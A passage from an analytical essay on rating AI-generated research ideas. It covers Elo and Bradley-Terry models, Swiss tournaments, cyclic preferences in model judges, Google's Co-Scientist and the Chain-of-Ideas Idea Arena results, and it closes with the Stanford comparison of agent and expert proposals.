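A lead of 14 points therefore gives an expected score only slightly above 50%. The CoI agent's leads over plain retrieval, 65 points with human judges and 177 with GPT-4o, correspond to expected scores of 59% and 73%. These percentages equal the chance of winning only if there are no ties. For example, an entrant that wins 40% of its matches, ties 38% and loses 22% also has an expected score of 59%.

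### The order of the matches

Elo ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose A and B both start at 1,200 and play two matches against each other, winning one each. If A wins the first match, it finishes at about 1,198.5 and B at 1,201.5, because the later result counts for slightly more. If A wins the second match instead, the ratings are reversed.

Giving more weight to recent results suits chess, where players improve and decline. But a written proposal doesn't change between matches, so its latest result is no more informative than its first.

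Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, measured this effect on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They kept only the 42 voters with at least 50 votes each, which left 4,321 votes on 20 language models. They then calculated the ratings 1,000 times, shuffling the votes each time. The ratings varied enough to make models of similar ability hard to rank.

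Even after averaging over the shuffles, Koala-13B was rated above Vicuna-7B, although Vicuna had lost fewer matches against both stronger and weaker models. Their direct matches did not show which was better, and they had beaten stronger models equally often. Liu and colleagues attribute Koala's higher rating to its many wins over weak models. In an idea tournament, a proposal could benefit in the same way from facing many weak opponents.

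### Fitting all the results at once

The usual remedy is to fit a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates every entrant's strength from all the results together. If *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the strengths of entrants *i* and *j*, the model sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))).

This is the Elo curve in different units, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 Elo points. A program then searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. It does so by maximising the log-likelihood, a sum over all comparisons:

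ln L = Σ [ *y* ln P(*i* beats *j*) + (1 − *y*) ln P(*j* beats *i*) ]

Here *y* is 1 if *i* won, 0 if *j* won and ½ for a tie. Shuffling the matches doesn't change the sum. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change it either, so the program has to fix one entrant's strength (or the average) as a reference point. Liu and colleagues show that, with this reference point and enough data, there is at most one best set of strengths.

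If A beats B in seven of ten matches, the best estimate of the gap between them is ln(7/3), or 147 Elo points. Suppose B also beats C in seven of ten, and A and C never meet. The model multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time. Such indirect evidence makes it possible to rank 200 ideas without comparing all 19,900 pairs.

The two methods are closely related because, as Liu and colleagues point out, each Elo update is a small step towards a higher likelihood, based on one match. K fixes the size of the step, so the ratings keep fluctuating even when they are near the best fit.

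The Bradley-Terry model has no finite best estimate for the strength of an idea that has won every match, because the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated strength increases. In a five-round Swiss tournament with 200 ideas, about six would win every match, and they would all be at the top of the ranking. A common solution is to add a small penalty for extreme strengths, but the size of the penalty then partly determines how far ahead those ideas appear to be.

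Counting a tie as half a win is convenient but loses information. Ten ties give the same estimate as five wins and five losses, but ten ties suggest that the ideas are equally good, while an even split suggests that the judge is inconsistent or that the agents' ideas vary in quality. Chen and colleagues also count "Both Bad" as a draw, so two useless proposals affect the ratings in the same way as two equally excellent ones.

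### Allowing for unreliable judges

The basic model treats all judges as equally reliable. The full am-ELO method gives each judge *k* an ability θₖ, which multiplies the difference in strength:

P(*i* beats *j*, according to judge *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

The method estimates the judges' abilities and the entrants' strengths together. A judge with an ability near zero is practically guessing, and one with a negative ability tends to pick the weaker entrant.

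To test it, Liu and colleagues corrupted the votes of up to half the judges, for instance by reversing the winners. Turning every vote into a tie hardly affected any method. With the other kinds of corruption, the ranking was disrupted about 30% as much as under ordinary Elo. The improvement was much smaller on the real votes, where the accuracy of predicted results rose from 0.749 to 0.758 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

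This method defines "ability" as agreement with the overall ranking, so it would give less weight to the votes of an expert who disagrees with everyone else. That is a danger when ranking research ideas, because that expert may be the only one who knows that an idea has already been published.

### How many matches a gap needs

Ratings need margins of error, which researchers often calculate by bootstrapping. From a set of, say, 6,000 comparisons, a program draws 6,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It fits the model to this new set and repeats the process. Chen and colleagues do this 1,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of an entrant's ratings is its 95% confidence interval.

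The interval accounts only for chance variation in which comparisons took place. It is too narrow if the comparisons are not independent, for example when one judge supplies a large share of them. It also does not account for a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer proposals, because every resample contains the same bias.

A rough rule for the margin of error follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If two entrants are closely matched and never tie, *n* direct comparisons give the gap between them a standard error of about

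347 / √*n* Elo points.

The standard error of the lead is 110 points after ten matches and 35 after 100. It takes about 120 matches for a lead of 65 points to be twice its standard error, and about 2,500 for a lead of 14 points. Matches against other entrants add some indirect evidence, but confirming a small lead still takes many matches.

This matters less when the entrants are agents, since an agent can keep supplying new ideas and play hundreds of matches. A single idea in a five-round Swiss tournament plays only five matches, so its final place depends heavily on luck, even if the judge is fairly good.

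### Testing the Swiss ranker on conference papers

Si and colleagues checked their ranker before using it on new ideas. They collected 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR in 2024, with the reviewers' scores and the decisions. They rewrote the papers in their proposal format, randomly paired accepted papers with rejected ones, and asked several models which paper in each pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%.

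They then ran Swiss tournaments on the 1,200 papers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and compared the average review scores of the top and bottom ten.

| Average review score | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten papers | 6.28 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 6.11 |
| Bottom ten papers | 5.72 | 5.24 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
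| Difference | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

The top group scored higher than the bottom group in all six tournaments, so the ranking does reflect something that reviewers value. But nearly all the improvement between one round and five came from the bottom ten, whose average fell by 1.03 points, while the average of the top ten rose by only 0.14. The extra rounds mostly helped the ranker find weak papers, but the agent needed it to find the best ideas.

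Ties add to the uncertainty. After one round, about 600 papers are tied with one win each, and any top ten has to be picked from among them. After five rounds, about 38 are still unbeaten.

Si and colleagues chose five rounds because that gave the largest gap. The fall from 1.73 to 1.30 after a sixth round is probably noise, because another round adds information and should not make the ranking worse. If papers' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points (an assumed figure), the gap between two groups of ten has a standard error of roughly 0.5, which is larger than the fall.

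The largest of six noisy numbers tends to be an overestimate. Five rounds may still be a sensible choice, but the gap of 1.73 probably overstates how well the ranker works, because the same papers served to choose the number of rounds and to measure the result. Choosing the number of rounds on half of the papers and measuring the gap on the other half would have avoided this.

A later test of the Swiss format was much less favourable. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025 from their titles and abstracts. They chose the papers to cover the full range of review scores. Rankings from an eight-round Swiss tournament had a correlation of only 0.080 with the reviewers' scores, which is not distinguishable from zero. Elo ratings based on about ten comparisons per paper had a correlation of 0.410.

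Having the model score each paper from 1 to 10 did as well as Elo, with a correlation of 0.422. Ten comparisons per paper require five model calls per paper, since each call covers two papers. When Huang and Zhou used those five calls to score each paper directly and averaged the scores, the correlation rose to 0.482. So the usual argument for tournaments, that models are better at comparing than at scoring, does not hold for every model and task.

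The Swiss format's poor result was not consistent either. When each method rejected the same share of all 11,513 scored submissions as the reviewers did, Swiss and Elo were almost equally good at separating papers above and below the acceptance threshold. Direct scoring did better than both. With the open model Llama 3.3-70B, the Swiss tournament had the highest correlation of the five methods tried, though it was low, at 0.140.

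One possible explanation is that a Swiss tournament compares close pairs in its later rounds, where verdicts are least reliable. GPT-4o-mini's Elo ratings put 64.5% of all pairs in the same order as the reviewers, but more than 75% of pairs at least four points apart. With a weak judge, matches between similar papers may add more noise than information. The Stanford ranker used a stronger model, so this may have affected it less.

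### When preferences run in a circle

Elo and Bradley-Terry both give each entrant a single score. This implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A is even more likely to beat C. A judge's actual preferences can violate this rule, called transitivity.

A cycle need not come from carelessness. Suppose a judge compares three ideas on novelty, feasibility and clarity, and prefers whichever idea wins on two of the three:

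| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Feasibility | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Idea A can beat idea B on novelty and clarity, while B beats idea C on novelty and feasibility, and C beats A on feasibility and clarity. Each verdict is reasonable, but every idea loses to another, so none is the best.

If each of these preferences holds in 70% of matches and all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the three ideas the same strength and wrongly predicts that every pair would split its matches evenly. If A and C never meet, the model predicts that A would win 84% of their matches, as in the earlier example, when C would win 70%. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) similarly finds that when preferences are cyclic, Elo ratings can still settle on a unique set of values, but those values depend on who plays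 whom.

Model judges produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare language models' answers to general instructions from the AlpacaEval test. For each instruction, they took answers from three models and checked whether the three pairwise verdicts were consistent.

| Differences in quality among the three models | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
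|---|---|---|
| All large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| First clearly ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Last clearly behind, other two close | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that flipped a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore not much more consistent than a coin. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent, but it had the most trouble with models of similar quality, where a ranking is most needed. Both judges are several generations old, and the answers they compared were not research proposals, so the exact rates may not carry over to idea tournaments.

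Position bias caused some of the cycles. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than assigning the order at random. Some cycles remained even when the order didn't affect any verdict. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Having it reason step by step before the verdict reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse.

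Averaging over many instructions removed all cycles among 20 models, in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Smaller inconsistencies remained, and they affected rankings that compared every model with a single opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. The Chain-of-Ideas ablations also used a single opponent, the full agent, so their scores are a weak guide to how the reduced versions would do against each other.

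Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin followed by a Bradley-Terry fit, which spreads the inconsistencies over many opponents but does not remove them. This raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking to 85.4%, from 81.4% for the usual single-opponent ranking. Correcting the single-opponent verdicts for the judge's preference for long answers had a larger effect, raising the correlation to 95.0%. Making both changes gave 96.4%.

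They also propose a format that works like a binary search. A new entrant first plays one opponent, and the result determines whether the next is stronger or weaker. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes five pairings, compared with 19 for a round robin, and the rankings were nearly as good.

None of these methods solves the problem in the three-idea example, where a single number has to represent several criteria. Chen and colleagues calculate a separate rating for each of their five criteria, which at least shows when a source of ideas does well on novelty and badly on feasibility. Someone choosing a project still has to decide how much each criterion matters.

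### The tournament inside Google's Co-Scientist

Tournaments can also be part of generating ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Google's Gemini models that proposes scientific hypotheses, mainly in biomedicine. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the paper's publication in *Nature* on 19 May 2026.

A scientist enters a research goal, and the system generates hypotheses and reviews them using web searches. Each new hypothesis enters an Elo tournament with a rating of 1,200. For leading hypotheses, the model simulates a scientific debate over several turns before picking a winner. Lower-ranked ones get a single-turn comparison, which takes less compute. When choosing matches, the system prioritizes new and highly rated hypotheses and tends to pair similar ones.

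The results then influence what the system writes next. One component combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the new versions compete against the originals rather than replacing them. Another component summarises the weaknesses that recur in debates and adds the summary to the prompts for later rounds. Scientists can also enter their own hypotheses.

Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses Co-Scientist produced later in a run had higher ratings than its earlier ones. On 15 difficult biomedical problems, its ratings also overtook those of other language models and of the experts' own best guesses. But the ratings came from the system's own judge, whose criticisms had shaped the later hypotheses. The increase shows that the system learned to produce hypotheses that this judge rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are not based on an independent measure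 of truth.

To test whether the ratings track correctness, they used GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They entered each question as a research goal, let the tournament rate the answers, and grouped them into bands of 50 Elo points. Answers in higher bands were correct more often. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

Easy questions could have produced this pattern if their answers tended to get higher ratings. Gottweis and colleagues therefore measured each question's difficulty by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times without the tournament. They also ranked the answers within each question, and the higher-ranked ones were again correct more often on average.

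The debates helped most where the choice was hardest. In matches between a correct and an incorrect answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash did equally well with a debate and with a simple comparison. When both answers had high ratings, the debate was more accurate. Debate also almost eliminated the model's tendency to favour whichever answer came second.

This is good evidence that the rating can identify correct answers to questions with known answers. Judging a new hypothesis is different because no one yet knows whether it is true, and the judge cannot rely on textbook knowledge. A hypothesis may also be true but not worth pursuing.

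There is much less evidence from open research problems. For 11 of the biomedical goals, the experts who had set them ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system had produced each. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and Gottweis and colleagues say that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings. But random ranking would give an average of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals, so Co-Scientist's lead over chance was small.

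Laboratory tests confirmed that some of the system's hypotheses were useful. In one test, oncologists picked five existing drugs from 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia, and three inhibited the cancer cells. This does not show whether the tournament ranked the suggestions well, because the tests included no low-ranked ones.

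## What Idea Arena found, and how well it matches researchers' choices

The CoI team built Idea Arena, a round-robin tournament, to compare its agent with other ideation agents and with published research. Each entrant supplies one idea per topic. GPT-4o and ten researchers judged the same matches, so the results also show how closely the model's choices match the researchers'.

### The topics, the entrants and the judges

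The ten researchers, who had all published at leading AI conferences, drew the topics from papers that interested them in Daily Papers, a selection of new AI research on the website Hugging Face. The papers dated from 1 August to 15 September 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o reduced each paper to a short topic, which the researchers checked. Each researcher contributed five topics, making 50.

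The seven competing programs were the CoI agent, the Stanford ideation agent (which the paper calls "AI-Researcher"), ResearchAgent, AI-Scientist, plain retrieval, GPT-Researcher and SciAgent. GPT-Researcher plans a research task in steps and retrieves sources for it, and SciAgent is a team of agents that draws on a knowledge graph. All seven used GPT-4o and Semantic Scholar, and the researchers put the programs' ideas into one format so that a tidier layout would not help an idea win. The eighth entrant, Real Paper, consisted of the ideas in the 50 papers.

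Eight entrants make 28 pairs per topic, so the 50 topics produced 1,400 matches. In each match, the judge gave separate verdicts on novelty, significance, clarity, feasibility and expected effectiveness. GPT-4o judged every pair in both orders. Its instructions were to give a short explanation before the verdicts and to ignore the order and length of the ideas.

Each researcher judged only their own five topics, making 140 comparisons and giving 700 verdicts. The researchers did not know which entrant had produced each idea. They had the same written criteria as the model, along with examples of strong and weak ideas. The weak example for novelty was a plan to improve image classification with ResNet, a long-established network design.

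### What the Real Paper entries were

Real Paper represents human ideas, but the judges read GPT-4o's summaries of each paper's motivation, novelty and method rather than text written by humans. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to use plain language and leave out experimental results and code, so the summaries did not reveal how well the ideas had worked. The researchers checked the topics, but *Chain of Ideas* does not mention a check of the summaries.

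This baseline is harder to beat than a typical researcher's proposal, because each idea came from a finished paper that Daily Papers had featured and one of the ten researchers had found interesting. But a summary by GPT-4o may omit the details that made a paper convincing.

Hiding the entrants' names also did little to prevent bias, because the researchers had chosen the papers themselves and could probably recognise many of the Real Paper ideas. A familiar idea may seem less novel, or more likely to work because the judge remembers the results, so the net effect could favour either side.

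The agents' literature searches could have introduced another bias. The paper gives no cut-off date for these searches, so an agent may have been able to find the target paper, from which its topic came. At least one search returned a paper from the same weeks as the target paper. The chain in the example about research ideation ends with the Stanford study, which appeared in early September 2024. An agent that found the target paper could treat it as the latest advance and propose an improvement, which would look more novel than the Real Paper entry. A cut-off of 31 July 2024 for every search would have removed this possibility.

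### How the experts rated the ideas

The published Elo scores from the human judges, which average 1,000 across the eight entrants, were as follows:

| Entrant | Novelty | Significance | Clarity | Feasibility | Expected effectiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Paper | 1081 | 1087 | 1139 | 1149 | 1126 | 1116 |
| CoI agent | 1122 | 1117 | 1095 | 1078 | 1097 | 1102 |
| Plain retrieval | 1021 | 1037 | 1032 | 1046 | 1051 | 1037 |
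| GPT-Researcher | 1003 | 1012 | 1006 | 1010 | 1014 | 1009 |
| Stanford ideation agent | 1016 | 986 | 1021 | 1002 | 995 | 1004 |
| ResearchAgent | 980 | 986 | 1017 | 994 | 991 | 994 |
| SciAgent | 938 | 949 | 928 | 929 | 926 | 934 |
| AI-Scientist | 841 | 826 | 762 | 793 | 799 | 804 |

The CoI agent came first on novelty and significance. Real Paper came first on the other three criteria and narrowly led on average. The CoI team considers Real Paper's lead on those three criteria unsurprising because its ideas had been through extensive experiments. The team attributes AI-Scientist's last place to its design, which starts from working code rather than a topic.

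The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the number of matches allows a rough estimate. In a round robin of *k* evenly matched entrants with *n* matches per pair and no ties, the Bradley-Terry model gives the gap between two entrants a standard error of about

491 / √(*nk*) Elo points.

With eight entrants and 50 matches per pair, the standard error is about 25 points. The CoI agent's leads over Real Paper on novelty (41 points) and significance (30 points) are less than twice that, as are its deficits on clarity (44 points) and expected effectiveness (29 points). Only its 71-point deficit on feasibility is clearly larger than chance would readily produce.

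The true uncertainty is greater than this because the verdicts are not all independent. Each entrant's 350 matches involved only 50 ideas, and one researcher judged each idea against all seven rivals. A researcher who disliked an idea would probably mark it down in all seven matches.

The CoI agent trailed Real Paper by 14 points on the average of the five criteria. If that average is no more precise than a single criterion, the results are compatible with an expected score for Real Paper of 45% to 59% against the agent. The agent's 65-point lead over plain retrieval is better supported, at about 2.6 standard errors even under this cautious assumption.

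Ten researchers liked the agent's proposals about as much as model-written summaries of papers they had chosen, when they weighted five criteria equally. *Chain of Ideas* concludes from this that the agent "matches human quality in idea generation", but the evidence is narrower, because no researcher wrote a fresh proposal for the tournament and nobody carried out the agent's ideas. The agent used a language model from May 2024, so newer models might do better.

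The result also depends on weighting the criteria equally. The agent would rank ahead of Real Paper if only novelty and significance counted. Someone with three months to finish a project would give feasibility more weight and choose Real Paper. The CoI team acknowledges the agent's weakness on feasibility, which it calls a critical bottleneck for automated research.

The team held a smaller tournament for experiment designs, without the Stanford agent and SciAgent because neither produces them. The results were similar. The human judges gave Real Paper an average of 1120 and the CoI agent 1112, with plain retrieval third at 1042. The CoI agent scored slightly higher than Real Paper on technical quality and clarity but 46 points lower on feasibility.

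### How often GPT-4o picked the same winner

The team measured agreement as the probability that two judges choose the same winner in a match. GPT-4o agreed with the experts more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Its figures rose between the October 2024 preprint and the version published in November 2025:

| Criterion | Preprint, 2024 | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 66.5% | 70.7% |
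| Significance | 71.0% | 75.8% |
| Clarity | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Feasibility | 70.2% | 74.1% |
| Expected effectiveness | 71.0% | 75.6% |
| Average | 70.8% | 74.9% |

In both versions, agreement was highest on clarity, which a judge can assess from the text, and lowest on novelty, which requires knowledge of other papers. The judging prompt contained only the topic, the two ideas and the criteria, so GPT-4o had to judge novelty from memory, and its training data ended before the target papers appeared.

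The main change between versions was the number of entrants. The *Chain of Ideas* preprint had six, giving 15 pairs per topic and 750 matches in total. The published version added the Stanford agent and SciAgent, which brought another 650 matches. The CoI agent's position hardly changed. In the preprint, the human judges had put it 15 points behind Real Paper and 56 ahead of plain retrieval.

The added matches do not obviously explain why agreement rose, and the paper does not discuss the increase. The scores for experiment designs are identical in both versions, so the team evidently kept those verdicts. If it also kept the original verdicts on ideas, GPT-4o must have agreed with the experts in about 80% of the added matches to raise the average from 70.8% to 74.9%. A rate that high would make sense if the new matches were easier to judge, but the experts' ratings suggest that they were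 slightly harder.

Part of the agreement reflects how unequal the entrants were. Based on the experts' average ratings, a judge that always picked the higher-rated entrant, without reading the ideas, would match the experts about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that could recognise AI-Scientist's weak proposals and Real Paper's strong ones would therefore achieve much of the 74.9% agreement, even if it couldn't judge a close contest.

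Ties make the figure harder to interpret, because the paper does not specify how it counted matches in which one judge declared a tie and the other chose a winner. The counting rule can matter a great deal. Ma and colleagues, who adopted Idea Arena's five criteria, had two researchers independently rank the same proposals. The two gave the same verdict in 44.0% of cases, and in another 46.0% one saw a tie and the other had a preference. Their agreement is therefore 44%, 67% or 90%, depending on whether those mixed cases count as disagreement, half agreement or full agreement.

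### One expert for each pair

No second researcher judged any pair in Idea Arena, so there is no measure of how often experts would have agreed with one another. The 74.9% agreement could therefore mean that GPT-4o matches a researcher's choices nearly as well as another expert would, or much less well. In an open review of the preprint, *Review of: "Chain of Ideas"*, Paiva (2025) asked about inter-rater reliability and how the team made sure that judges applied the criteria properly. Paiva described the results as reasonably strong but objected to the claim of "ideas comparable to human creativity", which the published version still makes.

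On reliability, the published paper acknowledges that only one researcher judged each pair, but argues that the large number of comparisons helps reduce personal bias. An added appendix describes the training, which was brief because the researchers were experienced conference reviewers and the team did not want to influence their judgment. The researchers could comment on the guidelines and examples, and began judging once the team had confirmed that they understood the criteria.

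Having ten researchers judge the 1,400 matches dilutes the preferences of any one person. Adding matches with the same judges would not dilute them further, because each judge would repeat the same preferences. More matches would also not show how much two experts would differ on the same pair. Asking a second researcher to judge 200 of the 1,400 matches would have measured their agreement to within about 7 percentage points.

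The team did not measure how often human reviewers agreed with each other in its own study. Instead, it compares GPT-4o's 74.9% agreement with researchers to the agreement between human reviewers in the Stanford study, and says the two are close. But 74.9% is far above the Stanford study's 56.1% for research proposals, and also above its figures for conference papers. GPT-4o is unlikely to predict experts' opinions better than other experts do, so the studies probably measured different things. The Stanford study compared one group of reviewers with another on ideas of more similar quality, whereas Idea Arena included some very weak entrants.

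Model judges also did much worse in that setting. According to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the most consistent model in the Stanford study agreed with the human reviewers only 53.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In Ideation Arena, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 59.5% on overall quality, the lowest of 14 models, while experts agreed with each other 56.8% of the time. GPT-4o's result in Idea Arena therefore does not establish its general accuracy on research ideas.

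### Where the rankings differ

GPT-4o and the experts agreed on the top two entrants and the bottom two, but not on the four between them. The table shows average Elo scores from each judge:

| Entrant | Experts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Paper | 1116 | 1130 | 1126 | 1149 |
| CoI agent | 1102 | 1129 | 1127 | 1120 |
| Plain retrieval | 1037 | 952 | 952 | 953 |
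| GPT-Researcher | 1009 | 1019 | 1018 | 1016 |
| Stanford ideation agent | 1004 | 1095 | 1095 | 1097 |
| ResearchAgent | 994 | 1017 | 1006 | 1015 |
| SciAgent | 934 | 836 | 836 | 834 |
| AI-Scientist | 804 | 822 | 841 | 818 |

The experts placed plain retrieval third and the Stanford agent fifth, while GPT-4o placed them sixth and third. For the four middle entrants alone, the rank correlation between GPT-4o and the experts is −0.4, so the high overall correlation comes from the entrants ranked highest and lowest. Four entrants are too few to show that the judges have opposite preferences, and the experts' own scores for these four are close together.

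When GPT-4o judged, the CoI agent scored highest among the programs with 1129 points, and the Stanford agent was the runner-up with 1095. The text of the published paper gives the 34-point margin correctly but names GPT-Researcher as the runner-up, though the table of scores puts it 110 points behind. GPT-Researcher was the runner-up in the preprint, before the Stanford agent was added, and the team apparently updated the margin but not the name.

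GPT-4o and the experts disagreed about plain retrieval mostly on novelty, significance and expected effectiveness, where GPT-4o's scores were 114 to 133 points lower. On feasibility, their scores differed by only 6 points. GPT-4o evidently rated plain retrieval's ideas as practical but unremarkable, while the experts found them more original and promising. In the experiment-design tournament, both GPT-4o and the experts ranked plain retrieval third.

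The Stanford agent's higher position may have to do with how it chooses ideas. Its original version picks them through a Swiss tournament with a model judge, and in Idea Arena it ran on GPT-4o, the same model that judged the matches. It averaged 91 points higher with GPT-4o as the judge than with the experts. Plain retrieval, which has no such selection step, averaged 85 points lower with GPT-4o than with the experts.

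The CoI agent has the same potential advantage, since it also uses a model judge to select its entry. Its average was 27 points higher with GPT-4o than with the experts, a much smaller difference. This is consistent with the agent selecting from only three candidates. The comparison can't prove that selection caused either difference, because the agents differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to enter each agent's first idea alongside its selected one and see whether the experts also preferred the selected idea.

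Expected effectiveness can, unusually, be checked against known results, because the ideas in the Real Paper entries came from completed research, and published methods papers usually report that their method worked. The experts rated these ideas as more likely to work than the CoI agent's, by 1126 to 1097. All three models favoured the agent's untested ideas. GPT-4o did so by 1181 to 1141, Gemini by 1156 to 1130 and Claude by a negligible 1188 to 1181. The experts may have had an unfair advantage if they recognised the papers. Even so, the models' preference suggests that they treated a persuasive account of why a method should work as evidence that it would.

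### Why agreement among the models is weak evidence

The three models produced almost the same ratings, but they agreed less closely with the experts. The Pearson correlation was 98.0% to 99.4% between pairs of models and 82.7% to 83.6% between models and experts. The rank correlation was 95.2% to 98.6% between models and 76.7% to 80.5% between models and experts.

Agreement among three judges is convincing if they make their mistakes independently. Language models probably don't, because their developers train them in similar ways on much of the same text. If all three tend to favor technical vocabulary or a long list of contributions, they will make the same errors. Adding Gemini and Claude to GPT-4o then provides far less new information than adding two more researchers would.

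Random noise in the experts' ratings is too small to explain the gap. By the same calculation as before, each expert rating has a standard error of about 16 points, while the experts' average ratings have a standard deviation of 92. Noise of that size would reduce a perfect correlation only to about 98%. Even if the true standard error were twice as large, the correlation would still be about 94%, well above the 83% observed. The models and the experts must therefore have differed systematically in what they valued.

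The correlations cannot show whether the model judge or the researchers were right. The ten researchers may share a taste too, perhaps for simple ideas in their own specialities. But the team chose them as the standard for testing its model judge, and the judge's agreement with two other models does not make up for how it differs from the researchers.

GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude also gave unusually similar scores to the two added entrants. On every criterion, their scores for the Stanford agent lie within 3 points of one another, and their scores for SciAgent lie within 6. For the other six entrants, the three models' scores on a criterion differ by 9 to 76 points. The paper does not explain this difference. The consensus does not depend on it, because the models also gave similar average ratings to the other six. But it involves the same added matches in which agreement with the experts seems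 to have been unusually high, and explaining either pattern would require the individual verdicts.

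## Model ideas against expert ideas, before and after execution

Idea Arena, the Chain-of-Ideas team's tournament, included no new proposals by researchers, so it cannot show how an agent compares with an expert given the same assignment. The Stanford group led by Si made that comparison in 2024, and in 2025 it reported what happened when other researchers carried out some of the ideas.

### The 2024 comparison

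Si and colleagues recruited 49 language-processing researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas. Twenty-four people did both, though nobody reviewed their own idea. The writers were mostly PhD students and had published 12 papers each on average. Of the reviewers, 72 had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals.

Every idea had to propose a new way of prompting language models. The writers chose from seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual performance, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. The agent then supplied one idea on the topic each writer chose. Eleven writers picked factuality, for example, so the agent entered 11 ideas on factuality. Without this matching, reviewers could have favoured one side because they found its topics more interesting.

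The writers had the same instructions and sample proposal as the agent. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Rewriting all the proposals in one style seems to have hidden which were the agent's. In a small test after the rewriting, experts who tried to tell the agent's proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

### How the Stanford agent produced its ideas

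The agent ran on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After collecting papers on a topic, it drafted 4,000 short "seed" ideas, because the team expected only a small fraction to be good. Each prompt included six example ideas, which the team had summarised by hand from published papers. It also listed the titles of all earlier seed ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

The agent still repeated itself so often that only about 200 of its 4,000 seed ideas on a topic counted as distinct. The team compared the ideas' embeddings and treated an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. They chose this threshold after looking at sample pairs, and the exact count depends on it. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the number of distinct ideas almost stopped growing, so another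 4,000 ideas would have added little.

A model judge then ranked the surviving proposals in a Swiss tournament. The study needed 4 to 11 ideas per topic, so the agent's entries were roughly the top 2% to 6% of its distinct ideas by its own ranking.

The study's first author also picked 49 of the agent's proposals by hand, to show how good the agent's best ideas were when a person chose them. Only 17 of these were also among the agent's own 49 choices, so the model judge and the researcher chose quite differently.

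### What the reviewers preferred

Each idea received two to four reviews from people who did not know its source. A review took 32 minutes on average. These are the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Experts' ideas | Agent's own choices | Hand-picked agent ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
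| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues tested the differences in three ways because the 298 reviews were not independent. The first test treated each review as a separate data point. The second averaged the reviews of each idea, so that every idea counted equally. The third used only reviewers who had scored both kinds of idea and compared each reviewer's average scores for the two kinds, which removes the effect of lenient and harsh reviewers. All three tests corrected for multiple comparisons.

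The next table gives the agent's lead over the experts in each test. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the two sources were equally good.

| Criterion | By review | By idea | By reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.80* | +0.76* | +0.94* |
| Excitement | +0.64* | +0.62 | +0.73* |
| Feasibility | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.34 | +0.38 | +0.42 |
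| Overall | +0.17 | +0.14 | +0.24 |

Only the difference in novelty held up in every test, and it was moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen agent idea would score higher on novelty than a randomly chosen expert idea about two times in three. The average novelty scores for both groups were below 6, the lowest score for an idea that is probably original enough for a new paper.

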